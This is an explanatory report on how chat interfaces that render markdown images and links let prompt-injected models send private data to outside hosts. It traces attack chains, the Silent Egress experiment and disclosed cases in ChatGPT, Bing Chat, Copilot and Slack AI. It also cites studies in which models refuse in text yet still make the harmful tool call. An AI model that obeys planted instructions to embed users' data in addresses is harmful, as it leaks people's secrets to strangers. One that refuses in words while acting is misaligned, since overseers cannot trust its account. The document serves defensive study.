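# How rendering links, images and code extends what an AI system can do

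## From a model's text to a web request

Rendering is the step in which an application turns a language model's text into what appears on a screen, including headings, tables, links, pictures, diagrams and, in some products, small programs that run inside the chat window. It makes answers easier to read and use. To show a picture from another computer, the application has to send a request for it, and that request can carry information out of the conversation without most users seeing it happen. If the application displays pictures from the open web, a model can therefore cause data to leave a chat even without a tool for sending messages.

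### Models, interfaces and markdown

A large language model receives text and returns text, though many current models also accept pictures and sound. The text it receives, called its context, includes the user's question, earlier messages, the developer's instructions and, in many products, files, emails and web pages that other software has collected for the task. The model predicts a continuation of this text, one small piece at a time. The model itself does not open network connections or draw anything on a screen.

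Those jobs fall to the software around the model, especially the interface, which is the application between a model and its user, such as a chat website, desktop app or messaging client. *A New Era in LLM Security* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat product as a core model supported by an interface (which the paper calls the frontend), tools that retrieve web pages, plugins, and a sandbox, which is a restricted area for running code. The paper argues that researchers who test the model alone miss the flaws that arise when one part passes information to the next. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-4 product of the time, the interface automatically displayed outside pictures that the model linked to in its answers, regardless of what they showed.

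Models usually mark such pictures and their other formatting in markdown, a plain-text notation that the writer John Gruber released in 2004 with help from the programmer Aaron Swartz. Daring Fireball's *Markdown* (2004), Gruber's page for the software, describes it as a tool that lets web writers type ordinary text and convert it to HTML, the language of web pages. Gruber wanted above all to keep the source readable, so the marks are unobtrusive. Asterisks around a word give emphasis, and a number sign at the start of a line makes a heading.

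A link in markdown is written as words in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets. An image is written the same way, with an exclamation mark in front. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) gives the example `![foo](train.jpg)`, which a converter turns into the HTML tag `<img src="train.jpg" alt="foo" />`. This tag makes a browser fetch the file and show it at that point in the page, without waiting for the user to click as it would for a link.

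MacFarlane's specification covers how software should parse markdown and leaves each application to decide how to display it. Implementations have also diverged because Gruber's original description left many questions open, so a document can look right in one program and wrong in another. Writers often notice late, because nothing in markdown counts as a syntax error. Likewise, a line in a model's answer may become a picture in one product and remain harmless text in another.

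### What a web address can carry

A web address can carry data as well as identify a destination. It names a host, which is the computer that will answer, and a path to a file or page on that host. A question mark and more text, called the query, may follow the path. MDN's *URI query*, a reference page for web developers, describes the query as data for the server to process, often a list of named values. For example, the words a user types into a search engine reach it inside the address of the results page. The server's operator decides the query's format and what to do with it, so the query can contain almost any text. Software can record a query even if it cannot interpret it.

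When a browser finds an image tag while building a page, it requests the image from its host without waiting for a click, since a page may hold dozens of images. The host sends the file and normally adds a line to its log. Hackaday's *Explaining Efail And Why It Isn’t The End Of Email Privacy* (2018) prints such a line from a common type of web server. The line includes the browser's internet address, the date and time to the second, the name of the image file, and the type of browser and operating system. The file name includes an eight-digit number. If the operator gives each recipient a different number, the operator can tell from the log who has opened the page.

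A secure connection, which browsers mark with a padlock, does not hide data in a web address from the host that receives it. *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (Miessler, 2015) points out that encryption protects the full address from eavesdroppers in transit, but servers often log addresses when they arrive, and browsers keep their own copies.

### The chain in a chat product

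The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry *LLM Response Rendering* (AML.T0077) joins the pieces above into one chain, which it outlines with a placeholder for the private data.

The chain starts when a product places untrusted content, such as a web page the user wants summarised, in the model's context. The context may already include the user's earlier messages or files. The page contains text that reads like an instruction, and the model follows it by writing, along with the summary, an image reference whose address includes a private detail from the context. The interface converts the reference into an image tag, the browser requests the image, and the host logs the address. In MITRE's schematic, the query holds one value, named "secrets", containing the words "private data", and the operator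 of the host receives those words. Security researchers call such a flaw zero-click because the user does not have to click on anything.

The two ends of the chain look very different:

| | On the user's screen | In the host's log |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | The summary that the user wanted | No trace |
| The image | A picture, a broken-image symbol or an apparently empty space | A request for a file, with date and time |
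| The image's address | Absent, because the picture has taken its place | Complete, including the private detail |
| The user | No sign that anything has left the chat | An internet address, a browser and an operating system |

MITRE's definition depends on this gap. The response contains the private information, but rendering hides it from the user. Someone who read the model's raw text would notice the odd address at once, but few people read it because interfaces are designed so they don't have to.

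The last part of the chain needs no attacker. Loading any picture from an outside host reveals to that host that somebody at a certain internet address opened the answer at a certain time. This small disclosure becomes theft when a stranger's text steers the model, which is the first part of the chain. That part is called prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) dates the discovery to 2022, when McHugh's team at the security company Preamble described it as "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison independently introduced the present name soon afterwards.

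In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instructions into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters for stolen data, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for somebody else's assistant to read it. McHugh treats the way results get back to the attacker as a separate component of the attack, the "return channel". This channel can be an image request, a link that the victim clicks, or an email that an AI agent sends on its own.

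Willison's term alludes to SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent fix at present. McHugh writes that they do not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. He cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous for defenders who expect a similar fix. The risk may never go away entirely. The later steps in the chain therefore deserve a defender's attention, because they are carried out by ordinary software, which can follow fixed rules. For instance, a website can send the browser a Content Security Policy that lists the hosts from which its pages may load images.

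Researchers have demonstrated the chain in one chat product after another since 2023. By July 2026, Willison's weblog had 45 posts on exfiltration attacks, which send private data to an outsider.

### Earlier cases in email

Much of this happened with email years before chat products existed. Once email programs began to display HTML, senders could include a tracking pixel, a tiny and usually invisible picture with a different web address for each recipient. Opening the message loads the picture, and the host's log shows who has read the message and when.

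Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018), in *I never signed up for this!*, measured how common this had become. Their program visited 15,700 websites and tried to sign up for their mailing lists, which produced 12,618 emails from 902 senders. They opened the emails in a simulated mail program that loaded outside content. About 85% of the messages contained content from third parties, and about 29% sent the recipient's email address to at least one of them in the URL of the requested file. They judged 62% of these leaks to be intentional. A blog post on the same research, also titled *I never signed up for this!*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes a single email from the deals website LivingSocial that contacted 24 third parties when viewed. All of these emails were commercial, so the figures do not describe a typical inbox.

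Some email programs respond by not loading pictures until the user asks for them. Microsoft's *Block or unblock automatic picture downloads in classic Outlook email messages* lists tracking pixels among the reasons for this default. Outlook for Mac has the same setting because a download can alert the sender that an email address is active, according to Microsoft's *Automatically download pictures from the Internet in Outlook for Mac*. When Englehardt and colleagues tested 16 email programs, five blocked images by default, and eight more did so only in messages they classed as spam. Blocking gives complete protection while the user is reading email, according to Princeton CITP, but it often makes messages unreadable, particularly when the sender has put all the text into pictures.

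Gmail and Yandex chose a middle course and fetched images through their own servers, which hides the reader's IP address and browser from the sender's partners. However, Englehardt and colleagues noted that this does not remove an email address from the image's URL, so the partners still receive it. Similarly, a proxy in a chat product can hide who is requesting an image, but it still passes on any data in the URL unless it changes or refuses that URL.

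The sender of a tracking pixel writes its web address in advance, so the address can contain only what the sender already knew, such as the recipient's name or number. Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Efail* that attackers could get around this limit in email encrypted with OpenPGP or S/MIME, the two main standards for end-to-end email encryption. An attacker who had obtained an encrypted message could alter it and send it to someone able to decrypt it. The recipient's email program would decrypt the text and then, while loading outside content, send that text to the attacker as part of a web address. The researchers found ways to do this in 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs they tested and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs.

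Poddebniak and colleagues wrote in a draft of the paper that people had until then seen loading outside addresses in email only as a privacy threat. Software makers had released fixes for several programs by May 2018, but the researchers later reported on their EFAIL website that other people had found ways around the first fixes for Thunderbird and Apple Mail. Drafts of both encryption standards also included countermeasures. In the meantime, the researchers advised users to decrypt their messages in a separate application, or at least to turn off HTML display.

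As that advice suggests, EFAIL resembles the chain in MITRE's catalogue. In both, one application holds private text and a stranger's content at the same time, and can contact the outside world when it displays them. In EFAIL, the attacker arranged the message so that the decrypted text became part of the address, and the email program did not choose what to send. In a chat product, the model writes the address and can draw on anything in its context to do so.

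## Why displaying output can count as an action

An assistant that can only write text can still send data out of the conversation by including an image in its answer. People who assess and restrict AI systems already treat a call to an email tool as an action. The case for treating displayed output the same way starts from the idea of an action space, the set of things a system can do to the world outside it.

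### Declared and effective action spaces

Researchers usually distinguish an agent's text replies from its tool use. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, divide an agent's action space into free-form text and structured actions, such as a web search. By their definition, text is for people or machines to interpret and does not directly change the environment, while structured actions can change it or fetch information. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a paper on attacks through tool descriptions, makes a similar distinction. At each step the agent either replies in words or calls a tool, and only the tool returns an observation. This is a fair account of what the model learns afterwards, but a reply can also have effects that are never reported back to the model.

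A tool call is also text. Zhang and colleagues describe special markers in the model's output that enclose a structured action, which software then carries out. A markdown image works in much the same way, with the exclamation mark and brackets as the markers and the renderer as the software. The main difference is that someone has listed the tool, but not image rendering, as something the model can use.

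A short formula makes the comparison exact. Let *s* be the text a model writes, *R* the interface that processes it, and *c* the current state of that interface, including its settings and any rules about which hosts it may contact. The effect of the output is then

*e* = *R*(*s*, *c*)

The effect *e* includes what appears on the screen and any side effect, which means a change or transmission beyond informing the reader. If *S* is the set of all texts the model can write, the effective action space in state *c* is

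*A*<sub>effective</sub>(*c*) = { *R*(*s*, *c*) : *s* ∈ *S* }

The declared action space contains only the effects of the listed tools. If *R* includes the software that runs tool calls, the effective action space contains the declared one plus everything that display adds. Display can add a lot. For example, 100 characters in a web address, each drawn from 64 symbols, can carry 600 bits, which is enough for a name, a card number and a password.

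The effective action space includes every effect that a model's output could produce, even harmful effects that a given model may never write the text to cause. Training and prompts change how likely the model is to write that text, whereas a change to the interface, such as blocking outside images, removes the effect from the space.

Computer security has long had terms for this distinction. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to objects it can reach directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those through other programs. In their example, Bob isn't allowed to open a file, but Alice is, and she sends him copies. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without permission. Karp (2026) gives a simpler example in a discussion among researchers in this field. A user has permission to invoke a service, and if the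 service updates a database in response, the user has authority to make that update. Similarly, a model has no permission to open a network connection, but it has authority to cause one if the browser connects to whatever addresses the model writes.

Miller and Shapiro add that permissions alone give an outer limit on authority. An analyst who also knows how the programs in between behave can work out a tighter one. In a chat product the renderer is one of those programs, so its exact behaviour determines how much a model can do.

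### One line of text in four interfaces

Suppose a model writes one line that embeds an image from an outside host, with the user's passport number in the image's URL. The model, the text and the list of tools are the same in every row below.

| Interface | What it does with the line | When the host receives the number | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain terminal | Prints the characters | Never, unless somebody opens the address | Nowhere |
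| Chat page that loads images | Fetches the picture | As the answer appears | The user's browser |
| Messaging app with link previews | Fetches the address to find a title and picture | When the message arrives | Often the messaging company's server |
| Log viewer opened a week later | Fetches the picture for a developer | A week later | The developer's browser |

In a terminal, the reader sees an image's strange address as text, and nothing leaves the machine. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, by contrast, loaded images from any host until OpenAI added a check on their addresses in December 2023.

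Messaging apps fetch a link's address to build a preview. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, points out that this produces the same type of request as a click. With previews off, the user would have to click to send the request. A single setting can therefore determine whether an AI system can trigger the request just by posting a link. Programs that post to Slack can opt out of previews for their own messages, as Willison (2024) noted, citing the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

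Text that an AI system writes may take effect only later, when another interface displays it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a case in which an application blocked a suspicious answer, but the image in it loaded when a developer later opened the record in OpenAI's log viewer. OpenAI reopened PromptArmor's report in January 2026 and indicated that a fix was under way. The text was harmless in the state that the application's designers had considered, but became harmful in another state that they did not control. An assessment therefore has to cover every interface that may later display the text. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) allows for such changes by formally defining separate bounds for the authority a program has now and the authority it may eventually have.

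### Older and parallel accounts

People have worried for more than fifty years that a program may send data out through an ordinary part of its work. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, but Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign.

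Lampson listed ways a program could leak data, including files, messages to other programs, changes in the load on the machine, and the bill for the service. The bill is the most similar to an image address because it has a legitimate purpose, but the program can encode other information in it. Lampson thought that a restricted form of bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but an unrestricted web address can hold far more data.

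Under one of Lampson's rules, a customer who confines a program must also confine any program it calls that the customer does not trust. By a "call" Lampson meant any transfer of control that the confined program causes. A model causes one when it writes a line that a renderer will carry out, so a developer who restricts the model's tools but not the renderer has confined only part of the system. Lampson's masking rule lets the caller determine everything the confined program puts into a channel. For images, this would mean that the product, not the model, chooses the addresses.

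The parallel is limited because the likely thief in 1973 was the program's owner, whereas in prompt injection it is an outsider whose text steers the model. A user with good reason to trust the makers of both the model and the interface can still lose data.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses source-sink analysis, in which an outside attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A web page that the assistant reads is a source. OpenAI's examples of sinks are sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. The approach belongs to the tradition of information-flow control, in which security rules govern where data may flow, regardless of what the data looks like when it arrives. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how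 to trace an agent's behaviour, dates this tradition back to the 1970s.

The analysis needs a complete list of sinks to be useful. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a method for tracing untrusted data through AI agents, defines a sink as a tool call whose input can cause side effects. An image address in the agent's final answer is not a sink under that definition, even if an interface will fetch the image, but it is under OpenAI's wider definition.

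Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison counts loading an image, or even offering a link for the user to click, as external communication. A chatbot with no tools can therefore meet the third condition by displaying an image or a link, and it meets the other two once a user pastes in a private document and a stranger's web page.

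In *Lockdown Mode*, a later post about a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, Willison (2026) argued that external communication is the easiest of the three items on the checklist to restrict without making a product much less useful.

### Permissions, lists of capabilities and safety tests

Many permission systems attach their rules to tools. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents inside other applications, with four modes that give the agent different amounts of freedom. The "plan" mode is meant to allow deliberation without side effects, and it denies file writes, memory writes and changes to tasks. Whether a plan has side effects also depends on the application that displays it. A plan shown in a terminal probably has none, but if a chat page loads outside images, displaying the plan there can send data out before anyone has approved it.

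Public lists of what a system can do have a similar gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents. Its sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the action space as the file system, commands, and tools connected through a common protocol. A separate field describes the interface as a chatbot in a terminal. The action list may be nearly complete for a plain terminal. To learn what an agent in a web page or messaging app can do, a reader would have to combine the two fields and also find out what the interface does with addresses.

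The Index leaves out products that only converse with users, since its criteria require write access to a computer and a choice of tools. These criteria suit a survey of agents, but they would be a poor test of whether a product can affect anything outside the chat. Staufer and colleagues observe that a single chat interface can both answer questions and act on the web, so users may not anticipate which requests have real consequences. When the interface renders output, even a plain question can have consequences that users may not anticipate.

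One remedy is to declare display as if it were a tool. In the experiments in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool has a label for its kind of effect, and the model receives general rules, such as asking for confirmation before any irreversible action. The paper argues that such a rule can carry over to unfamiliar tools, but only if the model is shown their effects. An entry for display could state that the interface will contact any host named in an image address. Data sent to an outside host cannot be recalled, so the rule on irreversible actions would then also cover images loaded from such hosts.

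Many safety tests measure whether a model refuses in words. But Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases in all six models they tested where the model refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call. They still found 219 such cases when the prompt included extra safety instructions.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often models that refuse a harmful request in chat still act on it when given tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets with and without tools. For the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call in the matching version. Under ordinary prompting, the share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Safety reminders in the prompt lowered it in all five models, from 25% to 3%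 in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

The comparison is imperfect because the prompts used with tools mentioned specific tools, so their wording differed from the prompts used without them. Command R's figure was also low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

Both studies concern tool calls, which a tester can overlook because they are separate from the answer. With rendering, the instruction to contact a host is in the answer itself. A tester who reads the displayed version will not see it, and one who reads the raw text may miss an image reference while looking for toxic language or a refusal. The same text can also be harmless in one product and harmful in another, so testers have to run it through the real interface and record the requests that follow.

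### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment that used network requests as its measure. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an assistant that automatically fetched any web page a user mentioned and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also contained fake secrets. They ran the assistant on their own computers with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and gave it a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of the page.

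Each hostile page contained an instruction to send a secret to a server that the researchers controlled. They placed the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). The paper's headline figure of about 89% matches the runs with redirects. Attempts to send the secret whole succeeded in 238 of 240 runs, and attempts to send it in pieces succeeded in 185 of 240. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

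In 95% of the 423 successful attacks, the secret leaked only through the network and the final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed these leaks.

The researchers then compared defences against the version of the attack that put the instruction in the body of the page, running each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the assistant tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
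|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: a warning to ignore instructions in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Prompt: tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: both | 57% | 57% |
| Network: allow-list of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Network: blocking of suspicious addresses and redirects | 83% | 0% |

In the formula, the prompts made a harmful *s* less likely, while the network rules changed *R*. The allow-list is the clearest case, because the model attempted the theft every time but never succeeded.

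This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers deliberately chose a destination that no reasonable list of permitted sites would include. They warn that such a list can fail when a permitted site is compromised or forwards requests elsewhere. They also tested two filters that check the content of requests, and no data left with either in place. Those results are harder to interpret because attempts also fell, to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other, even though both filters inspect a request only after the model has written it. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious values while the filter was active, but they do not explain how it could have detected the filter.

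The 88% rate does not measure the risk in commercial products. The test covered one small model and favoured the attacker by placing secrets directly in the context and using a minimal system prompt. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be easier to exploit because they follow instructions more reliably, but the study did not test this. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks of this type that it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. It also describes one from 2025 that worked in half of the tests.

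The assistant in Silent Egress leaked data through a declared tool. The experiment is strong evidence that a harmless-looking answer can accompany a harmful request, and that a rule outside the model can stop the request. It did not measure how often rendering alone would have sent the data.

### Objections to calling it an action

It is difficult to attribute the action only to the browser that made the request or the attacker who planned it, as a critic might do on the grounds that the model only wrote text. A story from the 1970s shows why. In *The Confused Deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy recalls a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at the computing company Tymshare. It had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in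 that directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

Hardy finds no fault in the compiler's code, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler extra permission. The compiler then held authority from both its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep the two separate. A chat product contains two such deputies. The model has the user's data and follows instructions in text written by strangers, while the browser has network access and acts on the model's output.

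Blame is a separate question from what a system can do. Even if the attacker deserves all the blame, the billing file would still be gone. The objection also excludes too much. When a model uses an email tool, other software reads the call and sends the message. If displaying an image doesn't count as an action because the browser fetches it, then no tool call would count either, and the model would have no actions left.

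Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name with the permission to use it in a token called a capability. The compiler could then write only to files for which it had received a capability. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to rules on information flow, which connects Hardy's story to source-sink analysis.

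Output should not count as an action merely because it affects somebody, since all text does and the idea would then be useless. An answer can persuade a reader to sell a house, but the reader still has to decide to sell. Staufer and colleagues draw a similar line between chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on what they read, and agents, which can cause harm directly. An image that loads by itself is on the agents' side of this line because no human decision comes between the text and the request.

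Links are a harder case because the user has to click them. But the user may see only the link's text and not know what its address contains. A developer who opens a log also makes a decision, but only to read a record, and doesn't expect this to send a request. A human decision should therefore count only if the person could see the effect and refuse it. By this standard, a bare link with a readable address is mostly text, while a link that hides private data behind friendly words is closer to an action. The difference is one of degree, but automatic loading clearly counts as an action.

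The last objection is that a model cannot be said to send anything if it has no idea its answer will be rendered. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies decision-makers who do not know all their options, such as a first-time player of a video game who has no idea that the game responds to eye movements. For each situation, the paper's model makes a useful distinction between the actions that can be performed and the smaller set of which the decision-maker is aware. A special "explore" action may reveal more.

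Halpern and colleagues assume that a decision-maker can perform only the actions it is aware of, which supports the objection. This assumption makes sense for a player choosing a move from a list, but it does not hold for text in a chat product, because the interface responds to the text whether or not the AI system predicted the result. Similarly, when the player in front of the webcam glances left, the character moves even if the player didn't intend it to.

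The action space is thus a property of the whole system, and a model's beliefs about its interface do not change it. Those beliefs matter for other questions, such as whether the model intended an effect or could have avoided it. A developer who wants to know what a product can do has to examine the interface, not just ask the model.

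## Images and links that sent data out of chat products

From 2023 onwards, researchers found that many of the chat interfaces they examined would load an image from any host named in the model's answer. In the first published cases, the image loaded as soon as the answer appeared. Later reports describe images that loaded in a different application after the conversation had ended, and links that leaked data when a user clicked them or a messaging app fetched them for a preview. The researchers extracted their own data, invented data, or the data of people who had agreed to take part.

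### ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023

*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, gave one of the first demonstrations. It described a website that adds hidden instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it, the model added a single-pixel image to its answer, with part of the conversation in the image's address. The user did not have to click anything after pasting. The instructions could also apply to later answers, so that each new question went to the image's host.

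The method was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers vary, so the same instructions sometimes failed. Samoilenko found it easy to extract a user's earlier prompts or a piece of code, but very difficult to extract passwords or API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services. If ChatGPT answered slowly, the user could also notice the attack as the text appeared. Samoilenko accepted that users should check what they paste, but concluded that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from including any markdown images in its replies. Willison (2023) drew attention to the work on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

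Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the image flaw to OpenAI five days earlier, according to *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. His version did not require the user to paste anything, because ChatGPT had begun to offer plugins, add-ons that could fetch outside content for the model. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* shows that a website fetched this way could take control of the chat and send out the conversation history.

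Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same weakness, and it could also read the web page that the user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* shows that a comment or an advertisement on that page could steer the model. The image address then contained a summary of the page and the conversation, and a secret from elsewhere on the page. Again, the user did not have to click anything for the data to be sent. Rehberger delayed the image by two turns to show that the planted text still controlled the chat after the first answer. Because a comment could carry the text, anyone able to post on a site could attack its visitors, as could the site's owner.

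Microsoft responded with a Content Security Policy that let Bing Chat load images from only four of the company's own hosts. Rehberger's earlier tests then failed.

OpenAI took a different approach in December 2023, when the ChatGPT website began checking with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before loading the image. Rehberger noticed the change a day after demonstrating the theft live on a consenting person, whose conversation details arrived at his server. In his first tests, the new check refused an address containing personal data, but he could still extract a few characters, slowly and more conspicuously than before. The check approved some addresses on his server and refused others that were almost identical. He could not find out why, because OpenAI had not published the rule, whereas anyone who inspects a site can see its Content Security Policy.

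The check also ran in the website's own code, so OpenAI had to add it separately to every other version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app did not have it in December 2023. According to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), the macOS app also lacked the check when it was released in 2024. The gap mattered more by then because in May 2024 OpenAI had introduced a memory feature, which stores facts about a user and adds them to the context of future chats. Rehberger showed that a hostile website, document or image could place an instruction in this memory that made ChatGPT send out the user's later conversations as well, so a single encounter with hostile content could cause an indefinite leak.

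OpenAI added further checks around August 2025 that stopped the attacks Rehberger had presented publicly, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Images still loaded automatically in some cases. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT displaying images and clickable links from a web page it had just summarised. Loading such an image revealed the user's internet address, browser details and the page the request came from.

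This is a smaller leak than the one in 2023, because the images in Permiso's scenario came from the hostile page and their addresses did not need to contain anything from the chat. Permiso also warned that a false security alert or a QR code could deceive users because it looks more trustworthy inside ChatGPT's own window. Permiso used Firefox for its demonstration but said the fault lay in how ChatGPT displayed the content. The Hacker News reported no response from OpenAI and no date for a fix.

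### The same flaw in other products

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had found zero-click image leaks in at least eleven products from five companies. *Trust No AI* lists five from Google (Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab), three from Microsoft (Bing Chat, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat), and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Discord. Rehberger calls this one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models.

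Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude by the end of 2023, as had Microsoft in Azure AI and Google in Vertex AI. Some fixes did not last or did not cover the whole product. Rehberger suspected that a later change had brought the flaw back in Google AI Studio, where Google fixed it in 2024. He also reported that some risks remained in Colab after Google's fix there. Anthropic's experience with mobile apps was similar to OpenAI's. Willison recorded that Anthropic fixed a similar leak in Claude's iPhone app only in December 2024.

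The same flaw affected GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers that works inside a code editor and can see the user's private code. Programmers often open files written by strangers, and these files can contain instructions for the model. The assistant's answer could then load an image whose address contained private data, without the user clicking anything. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Rehberger describes the flaw as very similar to the one he had demonstrated in Bing Chat a year earlier.

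GitHub responded to the first flaw in Copilot Chat by no longer displaying markdown images from untrusted hosts, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. After a second flaw in 2025, which used GitHub's own image proxy, the company turned off images in Copilot Chat entirely, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the Superhuman leak also involved products that already restricted image hosts.

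The same problem appeared at several companies, which suggests a common cause in how developers build these products. Software that converts markdown to a web page normally displays images from any address, and this does little harm when a trusted person wrote the text. Once developers connected this software to a model that reads strangers' text, they could no longer assume the text was trustworthy, and many noticed this only after an outsider reported it.

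### Images that loaded later, in another application

To test OpenAI's log viewer, PromptArmor built a mock identity-checking tool like those banks use for their customers. The tool gave the model the customer's documents and finances along with five other sources, and one source contained planted text from the web.

A second model blocked the suspicious answer, but the block also flagged the conversation for review, which made it more likely that somebody would open it. When a developer opened it in the log viewer, the image in the blocked answer sent out the customer's personal and financial details without anyone having to click a link. PromptArmor noted that a user's complaint about a strange answer could also lead someone to open the conversation.

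PromptArmor found the same behaviour in several of OpenAI's preview and testing pages, and in a starter application that OpenAI gives to developers. Even a company that displayed answers only as plain text in its own product could be exposed, because that setting did not apply to OpenAI's pages.

A second case, from May 2026, involves Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, email and messages. Microsoft's documentation stated that the agent asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, the company's messaging app. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the agent did not ask when the recipient was the user. Both Outlook and Teams could load outside images in those messages, so the messages could send data to an outside server. The exception seems reasonable otherwise, since a message to oneself does not normally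 reveal anything to others.

In the demonstration, the user had added a skill, which is a file of instructions, from an untrusted source. The user then asked for a summary of the week's work. The agent posted a message containing images whose addresses included download links for the user's files. Anyone with these links could use them, so the attacker could obtain whole documents even though a web address has room for only a short text. Opening the message in Teams sent the data to the attacker. Cowork's record of the task did not show the harmful content, even when the user expanded it.

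The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. It worked both when Microsoft's software chose the model and when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, then a more advanced option. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents, so it exposed more of them. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they show that the attack did not depend on a rare mistake by a weak model.

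*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) attributed the leak to unapproved messages combined with the way other software displayed them. PromptArmor likewise described the problem as a design risk, since each part was working as intended. It published the problem to inform users and did not announce a fix from Microsoft. In the meantime, administrators could block file downloads, but their staff could not then print the affected files or open them in programs such as Word.

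### Links that a user has to click

In August 2024 PromptArmor published a case involving Slack AI, a feature that uses the messages in a company's Slack workspace to answer questions. The feature searched the user's private channels and every public channel, including ones the user had never joined.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with an account in the workspace who leaves an instruction in a public channel that has no other members. The victim has stored an API key in a private channel and later asks Slack AI for it. Slack AI finds both messages and replies with a false error notice and a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker, who never had access to the private channel. In the demonstration, the answer cited only the victim's private channel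 as its source, which would have made the attack hard to trace.

The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and the victim had to ask a relevant question and click the link. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* treated the case as a threat from colleagues. PromptArmor expected that outsiders could also attack this way, because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files and an employee might upload a document containing planted text. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change and did not check this.

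A careful Slack user could have discovered the leak by hovering over the link, which displayed the full address, including the key. In February 2024, Rehberger found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, that hid the data even from users who inspected the link. An email from the attacker led Copilot to search the user's inbox and put the results in a link, using characters that computers process but screens do not show. The user still had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

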